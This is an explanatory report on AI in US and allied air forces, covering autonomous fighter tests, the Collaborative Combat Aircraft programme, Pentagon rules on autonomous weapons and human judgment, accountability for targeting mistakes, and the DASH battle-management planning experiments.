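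The 2023 dogfights are good evidence that a learned agent can safely control a real fighter in a close fight. DARPA has not disclosed who won, so they are no evidence that the agent fights better than a pilot. Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024, and his praise for the software is an informed opinion based on one flight. FlightGlobal identified the software in the dogfights as Shield AI's Hivemind. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, which developed the AlphaDogfight winner, in 2021 and also supplied software for the YFQ-44A.

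In May and June 2025, Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defence AI company, tested their AI agent, Centaur, in a Gripen E fighter with a pilot aboard. The tests covered combat beyond visual range, where the agent has to choose when to approach, shoot or turn away from an incoming missile. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire, but the missile shots were simulated.

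In the last of the three flights, on 3 June, the opponent was a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distance, the closing speed and how aggressively the other pilot flew, and at times cut off information from outside command systems. Centaur had to use data from its own aircraft's sensors. This was a harder test of perception than the X-62A had faced, although one flight against one opponent is a small sample.

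### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme

The US Air Force wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft to carry missiles and sensors ahead of crewed fighters, and to be cheap enough that it can afford to lose some. They could also attack ground targets, jam signals or act as decoys, according to Military Times' *US Air Force eyes autonomous Northrop Grumman drone for CCA program* (2026). In April 2024, the service gave contracts for the first batch to General Atomics, which built the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril, which built the YFQ-44A Fury. Both prototypes flew in 2025. In their names, Y marks a prototype, F means fighter and Q means drone.

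Mission software from outside suppliers first flew on the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A in February 2026. General Atomics flew the YFQ-42A with Sidekick, from Collins Aerospace, and an operator on the ground sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours. Hivemind later flew on the YFQ-44A. The tests were basic, and Jensen compared the software to a student pilot who first has to show that he can fly, stay in his assigned space and avoid other aircraft.

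In June the service ordered both aircraft into production. It also gave software contracts to six companies and paid three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, to compete further. It expects to choose its main supplier by summer 2027, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. In February the officer in charge had expected to settle both the aircraft and the software during 2026. The Air Force has therefore bought the jets before choosing their combat software. The common interface reduces the risk, since the Air Force can replace a poor program without scrapping the aircraft. The payment terms also help, because a company receives its full licence fee only if its software meets its users' needs.

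The Air Force's tests in 2026 mixed real and simulated parts:

| Test | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| February: an F-22 pilot directs an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone | Both aircraft, the orders and the patrol flying | The enemy engagements |
| July: a YFQ-44A fires an AIM-120 air-to-air missile | The aircraft and the missile | The target |
| October: an F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A | Both aircraft, the orders and the manoeuvres | The combat tasks |
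| November: a YFQ-42A fires an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay | The aircraft and the missile | The target |

The October flight came closest to the loyal wingman of the Flight Plan. ExecutiveGov reported that the F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A general instructions and left its software to work out how to follow them. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) says the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or the software involved, so outsiders can't tell how much the software had to decide. The public description would fit an order to turn left as well as an order to defend an area. The test also used only one drone, so it can't show how many a pilot could manage.

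The missile firings tested only part of air combat. A launch at a digital target can show that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and that the data link and launch sequence work, but not whether the aircraft's own sensors would find and follow an evasive opponent. Carrying missiles inside the body makes an aircraft harder to see on radar, but the missiles then have to get out safely, which is mainly why the internal launch in November was useful.

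Other countries had already fired at real targets. In November 2025 the Turkish manufacturer Baykar announced that its uncrewed Kizilelma had shot down a jet-powered target drone. In December Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, destroyed another target drone with an AIM-120 missile while working with crewed aircraft. Both shots tested the chain from sensor to missile more fully than the American ones, though a target drone does not fight back as a trained pilot would.

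The US Air Force plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that it also wants 500 ready for combat by 2032 and about 1,000 eventually. Going from about 150 to 500 would mean adding roughly 350 aircraft in two or three years. Factories might manage that, but the software would also have to be ready for combat soon after the service picks a supplier.

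In early December 2026, two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that the aircraft would join crewed fighters in a small practice attack on enemy air power and try the whole sequence of a combat task live for the first time. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the operations director of Jensen's unit, hoped the exercise would help pilots learn to trust the drones. He also wanted to find out whether the radio and the "target" button worked.

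## Choosing targets and releasing weapons

An engagement, the military term for an attack on a particular target, involves several decisions, and a pilot who presses a drone's "target" button makes one of them. A person or machine has to find an object, identify it, select it as the target, approve the attack, release the weapon and, if circumstances change, abort. Machines have done parts of this work for decades. The debate about autonomous weapons is mainly about selection and approval, because those steps determine who or what gets hit.

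### The steps of an engagement

| Step | What machines already do | What the Air Force studies expected |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Radars detect and track aircraft | Sensors that sift their own data and send only the useful parts (2010) |
| Identify | Software compares radio replies, radar returns or images with known examples | Software that learns to recognise targets (2009) |
| Select | Some missile defences and radar-hunting drones choose among the objects they detect | Automatic target engagement between 2025 and 2047 (2009) |
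| Approve | Some air defences can fire without approval in their automatic modes | Machines, if leaders allow it (2009), or people "for the foreseeable future" (2010) |
| Release | Computers calculate when to drop a bomb | More of the same |
| Abort | Some weapons accept new orders in flight | People who can override the machine at once (2009) |

Identification is probably the hardest step for software. The US Air Force's Flight Plan explained that target recognition in 2009 usually meant matching sensor readings to a template of the target. A template for a tank may fail if the tank is half hidden under a tree, and each new type of target or weather makes the search slower and more complex. Enemies also learn to disguise their equipment. The Air Force therefore wanted software that could learn. Neural networks now do much of this work, but they can also fail on objects unlike those in their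 training data.

Even accurate software raises many false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers. Its software recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes only 1 percent of other vehicles for launchers. It will flag about ten launchers and about ten lorries, so a weapon that attacked every flagged vehicle would be wrong about half the time, even though the software classified about 99 percent of the vehicles correctly. If a person checked the flagged vehicles and ruled out nine of the ten lorries, only one mistake would remain. But that person needs better information than the software had, such as a second camera angle or news of a food convoy, because someone who looks at the same picture may make the same error.

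Selecting a target and approving the attack can happen together or hours apart. A Reaper crew picks out one truck and fires at it. The crew of a Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The Harpy detects radar signals, selects a radar and dives into it. In both cases a person decides to attack, but the Harpy's crew approves an attack on whichever radar the drone selects, while the Reaper crew chooses the specific target.

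Releasing weapons causes much less argument than choosing targets. In many combat aircraft, the pilot holds down a button to give consent, and the computer calculates when to drop the bomb to hit the target and releases it then. Whether the crew can abort after release depends on the weapon. A crew guiding a missile with a laser can move the beam to open ground in the last seconds, but a crew can't send new commands to a missile that homes in by itself and has no data link.

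### Three official positions on lethal decisions

In the Flight Plan, the US Air Force expected AI to make combat decisions within legal and policy limits, not necessarily with human input. The Air Force would not let machines make lethal decisions until political and military leaders had decided whether and when to allow this, what limits to set and who would answer for mistakes. The Flight Plan called for that debate soon, so that policy would guide the technology. If leaders allowed it, a commander setting the level of autonomy for a mission or phase might, for example, let a drone attack radars freely over open sea but require approval for every shot near a city.

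A year later, Dahm offered an assurance that people would keep control of strike decisions, but he gave no date and, in that passage of the US Air Force's Technology Horizons, no reason. The same passage anticipates machines that plan their own missions and adapt as conditions change. It is unclear whether he would still have wanted a person to approve strikes once engineers could certify such machines.

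The Department of the Air Force's 2050 report sets a condition instead of giving Dahm's assurance: autonomous systems must be reliable, perform as intended and comply with the law of armed conflict, which among other things forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. The report adds that this does not rule out using them. Its passage on autonomy describes weapons that increasingly act without human input once committed to "a target, target class, or engagement area", and does not promise that a person will take part in each decision to attack. These options delegate very different amounts of authority, because a pilot chooses the target when committing a missile to one aircraft but leaves that choice to the missile when committing it to an area.

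American targeting doctrine has since moved closer to the 2009 forecast. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised guide to choosing targets without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that a new chapter on the future anticipates a shift from people initiating actions to people monitoring actions that AI initiates. The chapter also raises the possibility that American forces may need completely autonomous systems because of the speed of war and rivals' progress. A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply is compatible with the chapter because it describes current systems, but it doesn't bind the officials who buy later ones.

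### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 contains the Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced his version. According to the department, an official described the change as a clarification.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, used "human operator". Removing "human" changes little, because the 2023 text defines an operator as a person.

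A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Four particular enemy aircraft flying together are a specific group, but a type of aircraft is not. The 2050 report's weapons would therefore count as autonomous when a commander commits them to a "target class". An operator-supervised weapon falls between these categories because it chooses targets itself but lets an operator step in and stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the Pentagon's categories to more familiar terms: a semi-autonomous weapon has a person in the loop, and a supervised one has a person on the loop.

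Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment in advance by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, so a person need not approve every attack, although many readers assume that one must. American diplomats told UN talks in 2018 that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment need not mean manual control.

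Other parts of the directive make this more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its status and turn its functions on and off. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous 2012 wording. The criticism is fair, because "appropriate" sets no minimum, and officials could decide that a judgment a commander made hours earlier is appropriate for a very fast weapon.

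Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before forces field them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, review the weapon both times. The research chief joins them for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second. Before development, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check that tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it does not work as intended. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of "urgent military need", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained.

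Many weapons don't need this review at all. These examples apply the 2023 rules to an uncrewed fighter:

| What designers intend it to do | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack four aircraft that a pilot has picked out | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any enemy bomber that enters a certain area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down a mass of missiles heading for a crewed aircraft, with an operator able to intervene | Operator-supervised defence | No |
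| Shoot down aircraft that threaten another drone, with an operator able to intervene | Operator-supervised defence | No |
| Jam any enemy radar it finds | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor kinetic | No |

The exception for protecting drones is surprisingly broad. A supervised weapon that defends people can skip the review only for local defence against very sudden or very numerous attacks. The clause on defending uncrewed vehicles has no such limit. Both exceptions cover only "materiel" targets, but in military usage materiel includes aircraft, which may have pilots inside. Read literally, the drone exception would let an uncrewed fighter escorting other drones choose and shoot down crewed aircraft without senior review, provided an operator could intervene. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities.

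A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the review unless an exception applies. Inside the Pentagon, at least, this partly addresses Kendall's worry that a single switch could separate the two modes. Software updates are harder to handle. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The Air Force wants to change the mission software of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft quickly, so someone will have to decide which updates are big enough to require a new review.

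Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that implied no weapon had yet had to go through one, either because no proposal had met the criteria or because the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Later statements were more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as saying little about which weapons it reviews. According to AGORA's database entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, Congress included a section on notification of waivers in its 2026 defence act.

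An audit suggests that project teams don't always follow the Pentagon's looser guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. The survey covered six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four officials said their requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The directive is stricter, since a weapon that needs senior review can't enter service without a monitoring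 plan.

### Who authorised the missile shots

Uncrewed jets fired air-to-air missiles in at least four publicised tests between November 2025 and November 2026, and there is no sign that any of the jets decided to shoot by itself.

Boeing gave the clearest account of who approved a shot. In December 2025, its MQ-28 flew with an Australian F/A-18F fighter while the crew of an E-7A, a large radar aircraft, supervised it. The three aircraft shared data about the target drone, the MQ-28 moved into position, and the E-7A crew authorised the shot. That crew was farther back than the fighter pilot and had a wider view of the fight. It may be better placed to make the decision because it does not also have to fly a fighter, but it needs a reliable link over a longer distance.

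Operators on the ground control the Turkish Kizilelma, so presumably one of them ordered its shot in November 2025, though the manufacturer's announcement concentrated on the radar and the missile. US Air Force officials have said that people will authorise the use of weapons by Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Air Force's two firings in 2026 were at digital targets, so whoever gave the order did not have to identify a real aircraft or weigh the risk to anyone nearby.

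### Who answers for a mistake

Two days before the 2012 directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* (2012). It quoted the Air Force's forecasts, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and argued that courts could not fairly hold anyone responsible if such a weapon unlawfully killed civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had made a similar argument in 2007.

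Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack radar vehicles and it destroys an ambulance instead. A court can convict commanders for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But this commander had no reason to expect the mistake and cannot meaningfully punish a machine. The programmers did not intend the attack and perhaps could not have foreseen it. The victims' families could sue the manufacturer, but they would have to do so from a war zone, and American law gives military contractors considerable protection.

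Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, replied in 2013 that people can be responsible for an attack even if they do not control it at the moment it happens, because someone chose to send the weapon there. If the commander knew that the software confused ambulances with radar vehicles and that ambulances used the road, launching the weapon could itself be a crime, much like firing inaccurate rockets into a town. The Department of Defense similarly requires in the directive that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

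Schmitt's reply works well for reckless commanders but less well for careful ones. If tests show that a weapon picks the wrong target in 2 percent of attacks, a commander who orders 50 attacks should expect about one to be wrongful. The commander cannot know which one it will be, and may have good reasons to order each of them. Perhaps nobody is guilty of a crime, even though the mistake was predictable.

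Gaps in responsibility can arise even when people make every decision. In October 2015 the crew of an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for another building, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. Autonomous weapons would widen this gap, because investigators could no longer ask the person who chose the target what they saw and why they fired.

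It can also be unclear which commander is responsible. The US Air Force's Flight Plan notes that one drone unit could serve several regional commanders at once. If an operation failed, investigators might trace the cause to orders from a commander who was not running it. Autonomy would add software suppliers and testers to those who might be responsible.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has defended autonomous weapons by arguing that they might eventually make fewer mistakes than people. A robot does not panic or seek revenge, and it can wait to be sure of a target because it does not have to protect its own life. An incident from air defence gives this some support. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer system recorded that the aircraft was climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards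 them. The system was right about the altitude, but it had not recognised the aircraft as an airliner, and measuring height is much easier than judging intent. Human Rights Watch doubted that software could make such judgments, for example whether a frightened person is a threat.

A lower error rate might not mean fewer errors either. Suppose crews hit the wrong target in four of every 100 attacks and software does so in two. If the software also makes attacks so quick and cheap that a commander orders 500 instead of 100, mistakes rise from four to ten. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest when the number of attacks stays roughly the same, as it might when a drone defends an aircraft against a fixed number of incoming missiles.

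### The dispute over the rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. That would matter because the directive is department policy, which the Pentagon can change without Congress.

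Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has been in a dispute with the Pentagon over similar limits. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

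The courts have split over this. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld another designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the appeals ruling still stood, though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

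The dispute is about language models, not the software that flies fighters, but it shows a weakness in the phrase "any lawful use". No American law bans weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so a supplier that accepts the phrase relies largely on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That would be a serious concern if a company could switch off a weapon during a mission, but is a much weaker objection to a limit that both sides agree on before the government buys the software.

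States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. An expert group was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reported that 42 states argued in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles require appropriate judgment and clear human responsibility.

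The choice between these phrases could affect which weapons are allowed. A Harpy crew exercises judgment when it launches the drone but has little control over which radar the drone attacks. A rule based on judgment might therefore allow the Harpy as it is, while a rule based on control might limit how far the drone could search or require a link to its crew. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a text that the others support. If they did agree on a treaty, members would still have Kendall's problem of checking what the software does.

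Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would go beyond the two countries' 2024 understanding, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included this commitment. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Being "involved" could also mean very little, since the crew that launches a Harpy is involved in its attack without choosing the target.

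## Planning and battle management

Before a pilot or a drone attacks, someone has to decide which aircraft will go, what they will carry and where they will refuel. In the US Air Force, an air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the flying in a region, makes most of these decisions. The US Air Force's *The Air Operations Center* (2020) lists five divisions. The strategy division works out what the air campaign should achieve, and the combat plans division turns these aims into detailed orders. The combat operations division runs the current day's flying and changes the orders when something goes wrong. The other two handle intelligence and air transport, which includes refuelling.

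The centre's main product is the air tasking order, which tells units what to fly. An order usually covers 24 hours and takes between 44 and 96 hours to prepare, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*, so planners are always working on several days' orders at once. Part of the plan is out of date by the time aircraft take off because, for example, a tanker has broken down or a missile launcher has appeared in a new place. Battle management means reassigning aircraft, sensors and weapons during the fight. Battle managers work in operations centres, radar aircraft or ground control units.

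Dahm told a conference in 2010 that operations centres would benefit from autonomy, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He said people there were already reaching the limits of how much information they could handle and how fast. The work also suits software because it involves turning data into orders, not controlling an aircraft. A person can also reject a bad plan before anyone takes off, while a bad manoeuvre in a dogfight can't be reviewed in advance.

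Software can't shorten the whole cycle, though. The Air Force attributes its length to physical constraints, such as distant airfields and the need to ready aircraft and crews. Even if a computer finished the plan in eight seconds, ground crews would still have to load the bombs. Faster planning helps most with changes during the day, when armed aircraft are already in the air.

### The demonstration planned for 2017

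The US Air Force's Technology Horizons set four "grand challenges", each meant to end in a large demonstration. One, with a target date of 2017, was to build trusted decision-making systems that needed little or no human intervention. Engineers would set up a realistic copy of a combined (multinational) air operations centre and feed it recorded or realistic data. Software would then take over some or all decisions in areas such as battle management, deployment planning and logistics.

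Dahm's team wanted engineers to flood the software with data, corrupt some of it, and compare the quality of the software's decisions with that of human operators' decisions. They would also measure how much trust the system had earned and compare that with its performance. Corrupted data matters because an enemy can supply it. If a false message puts a tanker 600 kilometres from where it was five minutes ago, an experienced planner will probably suspect the message, but a program that accepts its inputs without checking them may send fighters that need fuel to the wrong place.

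There is no public sign that the Air Force ever held this demonstration. Its two leaders had promised in their foreword to pursue the grand challenges. But in November 2015, two years before the deadline, Zacharias (2015), in *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*, told a congressional subcommittee that the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on autonomy centred on teams of people and machines. His examples included a program that picked map coordinates out of chat messages for intelligence analysts and a planner for groups of uncrewed vehicles, neither of which came close to running an operations centre. He also noted that much of the Pentagon's effort went into "autonomy in motion", meaning robots and uncrewed vehicles, rather than "autonomy at rest", which includes planning software.

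In 2021, years after the deadline, the research organisation RAND was still examining for the Air Force whether and how AI could help with planning and command. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) offered a framework for judging which kinds of AI suit which command problems, a step that would normally come before a demonstration. In April 2025 the Air Force Research Laboratory (2025) still listed autonomy for command and control among its development interests. A successful demonstration could have been classified, but these later documents make it unlikely that one took place.

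### How software builds a plan

The Air Force's current approach uses a model, developed by Colonel Jonathan Zall in 2022, that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains how one decision feeds the next. Someone first decides whether an object calls for action, then picks the best available weapon or other means of dealing with it, and then plans how to use it, including the supporting aircraft, routes and timing. The Air Force hopes to buy a small program, or "microservice", for each decision.

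The companies involved have not published their methods, but an invented example shows the sort of calculation that planning software makes. Suppose a commander has two aircraft and two targets, and each aircraft can attack only once. The table gives the probability that each attack would destroy its target.

| | Missile launcher | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bomber | 0.8 | 0.3 |

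Sending the fighter after the radar and the bomber after the launcher destroys 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 targets on average. A hurried planner might instead start with the best single match and send the fighter after the launcher. That leaves the bomber for the radar and lowers the average to 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Sending both aircraft after the radar would destroy it with probability 1 − (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86, barely better than the fighter's 0.8 alone, and the launcher would survive.

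If the launcher will drive away in 30 minutes and the bomber is 40 minutes from it, the software has to discard the better plan and go back to 1.2. The plan must also account for fuel. The fighter can stay up for another 60 minutes, but it needs 15 to reach the launcher, 10 to find and attack it, and 45 to get to a base. That leaves it 10 minutes short, so the plan needs a tanker and a place for it to wait out of range of enemy missiles.

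Risk is harder to score because the software needs a value for what might be lost. Suppose the fighter has a 10 percent chance of being lost, and the commander values it at three targets. The expected loss is 0.3, which cuts the plan's score from 1.2 to 0.9. Adding a jamming aircraft that halves the chance of loss would raise the score to 1.05. If the commander valued the fighter at ten targets instead, the score without the jammer would be only 0.2. A computer can easily do this arithmetic, but the ranking depends on a number that a person has to supply, which is why Hinote expected commanders to spend so much time putting their intentions into software.

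With ten aircraft and ten targets, there are 3.6 million ways to pair them off. Algorithms can find the best pairing without trying them all, but the problem soon gets harder because one choice can affect another. For example, two strikes may need the same tanker at the same time. Planning programs therefore often look for good plans without proving that any is the best. Some tools may also use a language model to read the commander's written guidance. The model can misread military jargon or invent facts, so developers try to base its output on a checked table of weapons and their effects.

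### DASH-1 and DASH-2

The nearest public equivalent of the 2017 demonstration is the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which began eight years late and on a much smaller scale. The 805th Combat Training Squadron in Las Vegas hosts DASH. Software teams have about two weeks to build tools for one battle-management decision, and military battle managers try the tools in a simulated fight. Like the 2017 plan, DASH compares software with people, but it covers narrow tasks and leaves the final decision to a person. No DASH test with deliberately corrupted data has been announced.

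Deb Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of the squadron's parent wing, reported most of the official results. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) described DASH-1, held in April 2025. Four companies and a team of the squadron's own programmers wrote software to work out which actions toward an object, from attacking it to rescuing it, were possible, permitted and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then worked through similar scenarios with the new software.

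With the software, the battle managers' average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been without it. The programs also responded to more than twice as many problems as people had alone and produced three times as many valid answers, at about the same error rate. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the battle managers had already worked through one scenario when they got the software. Giving half of them the software first would have separated the two effects.

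In July 2025, military programmers and six companies built tools that matched weapons to targets for DASH-2, an Air Force wargame. A reporter watched part of the event for DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The teams tested their code in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the battle managers, who told them what to fix. When a task arrived, the software produced a ranked list of options, often with reasons. One airman said the same job had taken about ten minutes without the software.

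The lists also included options that the battle managers might not have considered, such as Navy destroyers, Army missile-defence batteries, satellites and cyber operations. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. The wider range of options may prove as useful as the speed, since few people know the equipment of every service well.

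The reported speeds vary widely. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, another member of the programme, said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. Ohlund and Claude may have been measuring different things, perhaps an average across tools in one case and a single fast tool in the other.

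Claude added that not all of the software's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor might not detect the target. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said the tools also gave some inaccurate results and failed to recognise a message.

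Claude's account and the official finding that the software was about as accurate as people can both be true if people also wrote plans that would fail. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. A programmer can correct such a fault once for all future plans, but the software will keep repeating it until someone finds it.

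### The 97 percent result

For DASH-3, held in September 2025, six companies and the squadron's programmers built tools that generated whole courses of action. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft after an attack on their base, to more unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

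*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reported in January that the best tool produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of them were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from a language model.

Ohlund himself gave the most important reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the battle managers under stress and given them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand, and people forgot parts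 of it under pressure. The winning company had prepared that material for its software by cleaning up the spreadsheets and converting the written guidance into a usable form. The experiment therefore compared well-prepared software with poorly prepared people. Crews may also face unfamiliar problems in a real war, but the result is weak evidence of how the software would compare with an experienced staff doing its usual job.

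The 97 percent is also the best tool's score, while the 48 percent describes people in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the results tends to overstate how good it is. If seven equally good tools each wrote viable plans 90 percent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, there would be about a 76 percent chance that at least one tool would get 29 or more right (29 out of 30 is 97 percent). The organisers have not published how many plans they judged, the scoring rules or the other tools' results, so outsiders can't correct for this. Such luck could explain a few percentage points of the gap between 97 and 48, but nowhere near all of it.

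Weather is a bigger gap in the evidence, given the cloudy-weather mistake in DASH-2. Henley explained that the DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A plan that relied on an infrared weapon might therefore have passed in DASH-3 but failed under real clouds. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager, called some of the software's answers "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not to use as they were.

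All of these results come from the people who ran the experiments and want to buy the software. But they volunteered many of the weaknesses, which makes their account more believable. Ohlund said that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for use, and that building courses of action is only one of the 13 battle-management decisions.

### The 2026 rounds

DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025) reported that the squadron tried AI planning tools in a larger experiment in November 2025 with three other American services and the Five Eyes allies (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). The Air Force then connected the tools from the first three DASH rounds in a two-week experiment called MASH in May 2026. One program suggested possible actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third built the plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force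 combine multiple AI tools* reported that each simulation used programs from different companies, and that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

A chain of programs can also pass on mistakes. If three programs are each right 97 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the plan, about 91 percent of plans will be sound. That falls to 73 percent if each program is right 90 percent of the time. Later programs might catch some earlier mistakes, but only if their designers give them the necessary information. In July 2026, Ohlund said that his staff were still analysing the data and that early trends resembled those from the earlier rounds.

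The best indication of the practical benefit comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager at MASH. He told Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could do five or six in that time with the software. This is one person's estimate, and the team's week of practice may explain some of the gain. But the estimate covers people and software working together, and a five- or sixfold gain is far smaller than the 400-fold difference in writing plans.

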